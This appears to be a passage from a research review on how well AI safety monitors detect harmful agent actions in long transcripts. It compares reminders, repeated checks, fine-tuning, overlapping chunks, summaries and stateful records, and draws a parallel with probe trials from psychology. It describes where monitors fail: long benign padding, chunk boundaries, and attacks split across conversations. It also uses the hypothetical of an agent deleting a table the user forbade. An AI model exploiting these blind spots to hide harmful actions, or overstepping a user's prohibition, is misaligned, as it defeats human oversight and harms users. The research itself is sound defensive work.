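The reminders helped monitors catch obvious actions, but they did not help with the subtler actions from MonitorBench when 300,000 tokens of benign activity came before and after. A reminder may let the model judge each action while it is still recent and use that judgement in its final verdict. If so, reminders would help only when the monitor can recognise the action as soon as it reads it. The researchers did not examine the models' internal processing, so this explanation is speculative.

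They also ran the monitor at several points in a session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks improved detection, because a harmful action was more likely to be near the end of the text at one of them. Unlike chunking, this method preserves all the earlier context, but it also leaves the monitor with long inputs. It can be expensive too. If a transcript has *L* tokens and the monitor makes *k* evenly spaced checks, it reads

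*L*(1 + 2 + … + *k*)/*k* = *L*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens in total. Twenty checks of a 500,000-token transcript take 5.25 million tokens, or 10.5 times as many as one reading. Reusing the computation for text that the monitor has already processed could reduce the cost. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm, and the study did not measure false alarms precisely enough to show how much this matters.

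More reasoning usually helped, but raising the reasoning limit did not always make a model reason more. Claude Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget.

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 further on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. One training set consisted of real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks inserted. Training on it greatly improved detection of very similar attacks but produced no statistically significant improvement on padded MonitorBench transcripts. The other set used artificial records, such as a log of company spending with rules about who needed approval. Training on these records helped slightly with the one-line attacks and made the model worse on MonitorBench. Adding more varied logs did not solve the problem.

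Long training examples worked much better for one of Kramár and colleagues' probes, but that probe only had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. MonitorBench requires a monitor to notice something dangerous among an agent's ordinary actions. The failures with GPT-4.1 suggest that the training data must include both long inputs and the kinds of harm that the monitor will face.

Some monitors may not need any of these remedies. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points of accuracy as sessions grew, while the other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would decline, so an operator has to test a monitor on long inputs to learn whether extra readings are worthwhile.

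### Probe trials

Psychologists have looked for similar remedies for the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing half of a display at a time did not reduce the effect, and neither did showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

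The researchers had more success with probe trials, which are extra trials with a known target. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. For one group, the researchers scattered 50 probe trials among 250 ordinary ones. After a student answered a probe trial, a red circle marked the T. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the session included probes, and their false-alarm rate did not change detectably.

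The second experiment had two rare targets, a T and an O. The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more students improved at finding it, and they did not improve at finding a target that never appeared in them.

In a third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Four fifths of the probes showed one target and the rest showed the other. The overall hit rate rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before answering "absent", with or without probes, but the probes led them to favour letters that resembled the more common probe target early in a search. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

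Reminders to a monitor are only loosely similar, because they repeat an instruction without showing examples. Further training on inserted attacks is a closer parallel, because in both cases examples improved detection of similar targets and did little or nothing for different ones. But training changes a model permanently, while a monitor without memory carries nothing over from one transcript to the next, so mixing known attacks into its stream of work would not help it detect others.

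The known attacks would still be useful for measuring performance. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly to track each screener's performance. An operator could similarly insert known harmful actions into copies of real transcripts and check how the hit rate changes with transcript length.

### Harm whose parts fall in different chunks

A detector that reads each chunk separately can't detect harm that depends on comparing two chunks. When an agent deletes a database table 200 steps after the user forbade it, the chunk with the deletion may be identical to one from a session in which the user allowed the deletion. No threshold can then separate the two sessions, because the detector receives the same evidence about the deletion in both.

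*The Oversight Gap* illustrates the same point for whole transcripts. When the transcript contained no information about the fact that decided the correct verdict, monitors were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, whether the transcript was a two-line exchange or a 16-turn session.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. The monitors that Han and colleagues tested rejected many correct plans when they could not see the results of earlier actions. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that whether a chat message is benign or unsafe can depend on the surrounding conversation, for instance when an adult is grooming a child. The study grouped messages into blocks of 50 lines to preserve this context without making the inputs too long.

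#### Overlapping chunks

A chunk boundary can split a harmful passage. If chunks have 128 words and do not overlap, a boundary will split a randomly placed 100-word passage about 77% of the time, compared with 19% for 512-word chunks. The detector may still recognise the passage from one of the pieces, but each piece contains less evidence.

Overlap prevents such cuts. If each chunk has *W* words and shares *V* of them with the next, every passage of up to *V* words fits inside at least one chunk. The amount of text to read rises by a factor of *W*/(*W* − *V*). For example, an overlap of 128 words between 512-word chunks keeps any 100-word passage whole in at least one chunk and increases the amount of text to read by a third.

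Where the input is split also matters. To search for evidence rather than harm, *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) divided agent records into windows of about 500 tokens with an overlap of 64. Boundaries still split 1.6% to 2.1% of the relevant passages when windows could run from one tool call into the next, compared with 0.9% when each window stayed within a single tool input or output. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system that cuts only at safe points between steps and carries some memory forward, because arbitrary cuts separate actions from their results.

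Overlap cannot connect a prohibition with a deletion 200 steps later unless the chunks are almost as long as the transcript. Using several chunk sizes at once is a compromise. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends this for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It averages evidence over windows of queries. Small windows work best for isolated events, which a large window would dilute, while large windows work best for misuse that is rare but repeated. If a share *p* of queries is triggered, a window of *W* queries contains *Wp* triggered ones on average, so at *p* = 1% a window needs 100 queries to contain an average of one. The same approach could help detect harassment spread over many messages, but each additional window size adds chances for false alarms.

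#### Summaries

Another approach is to summarise each part and then judge the summaries together. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues introduced such a system at Anthropic to monitor AI that operates a computer. They described it as early research. One model summarises each interaction, and a second step combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use.

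*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested this method with two Claude models as monitors. Summaries improved detection for both, but more for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison measures success at monitoring harmful tasks, so it does not show whether false alarms also changed.

Summaries work only if they keep the details that turn out to matter. A model summarises the start of a session without information about what the agent will do later, so it may leave out a brief instruction about one table, or shorten an email address in which one wrong letter would have revealed a fraud.

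#### Running records

A monitor can also keep a running record as it reads. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far a conversation has drifted from its original subject, what it has disclosed and whether the model's refusals have softened. The monitor can then respond to a gradual change that no single message would reveal.

The best evidence for such records comes from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which tested a monitor with memory on cyberattacks split across several conversations. The monitor detected 81% to 87% of the attacks, with false alarms on 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor detected 75%, with false alarms on 2.7%. At some settings, the monitor with memory detected more attacks with fewer false alarms, which lowering the standard monitor's threshold could not achieve. It also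 stopped attacks earlier.

For the forbidden deletion, the record could be a list of everything the user has prohibited or permitted. The operator would collect these instructions in a first pass and attach the list to every chunk. The prohibition and the deletion would then be in the same short input instead of 200 steps apart. Each chunk would take more compute to process, and the list would have to include later changes, such as the user withdrawing the prohibition.

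None of these studies tested such a list. Researchers could test one by comparing three methods on the same long sessions: reading everything at once, reading plain chunks, and reading chunks with the list attached. Half of the sessions would contain a forbidden deletion and half a permitted one. Reading plain chunks should do no better than chance at telling them apart, and any improvement from adding the list would show how much of the missing connection it restores.
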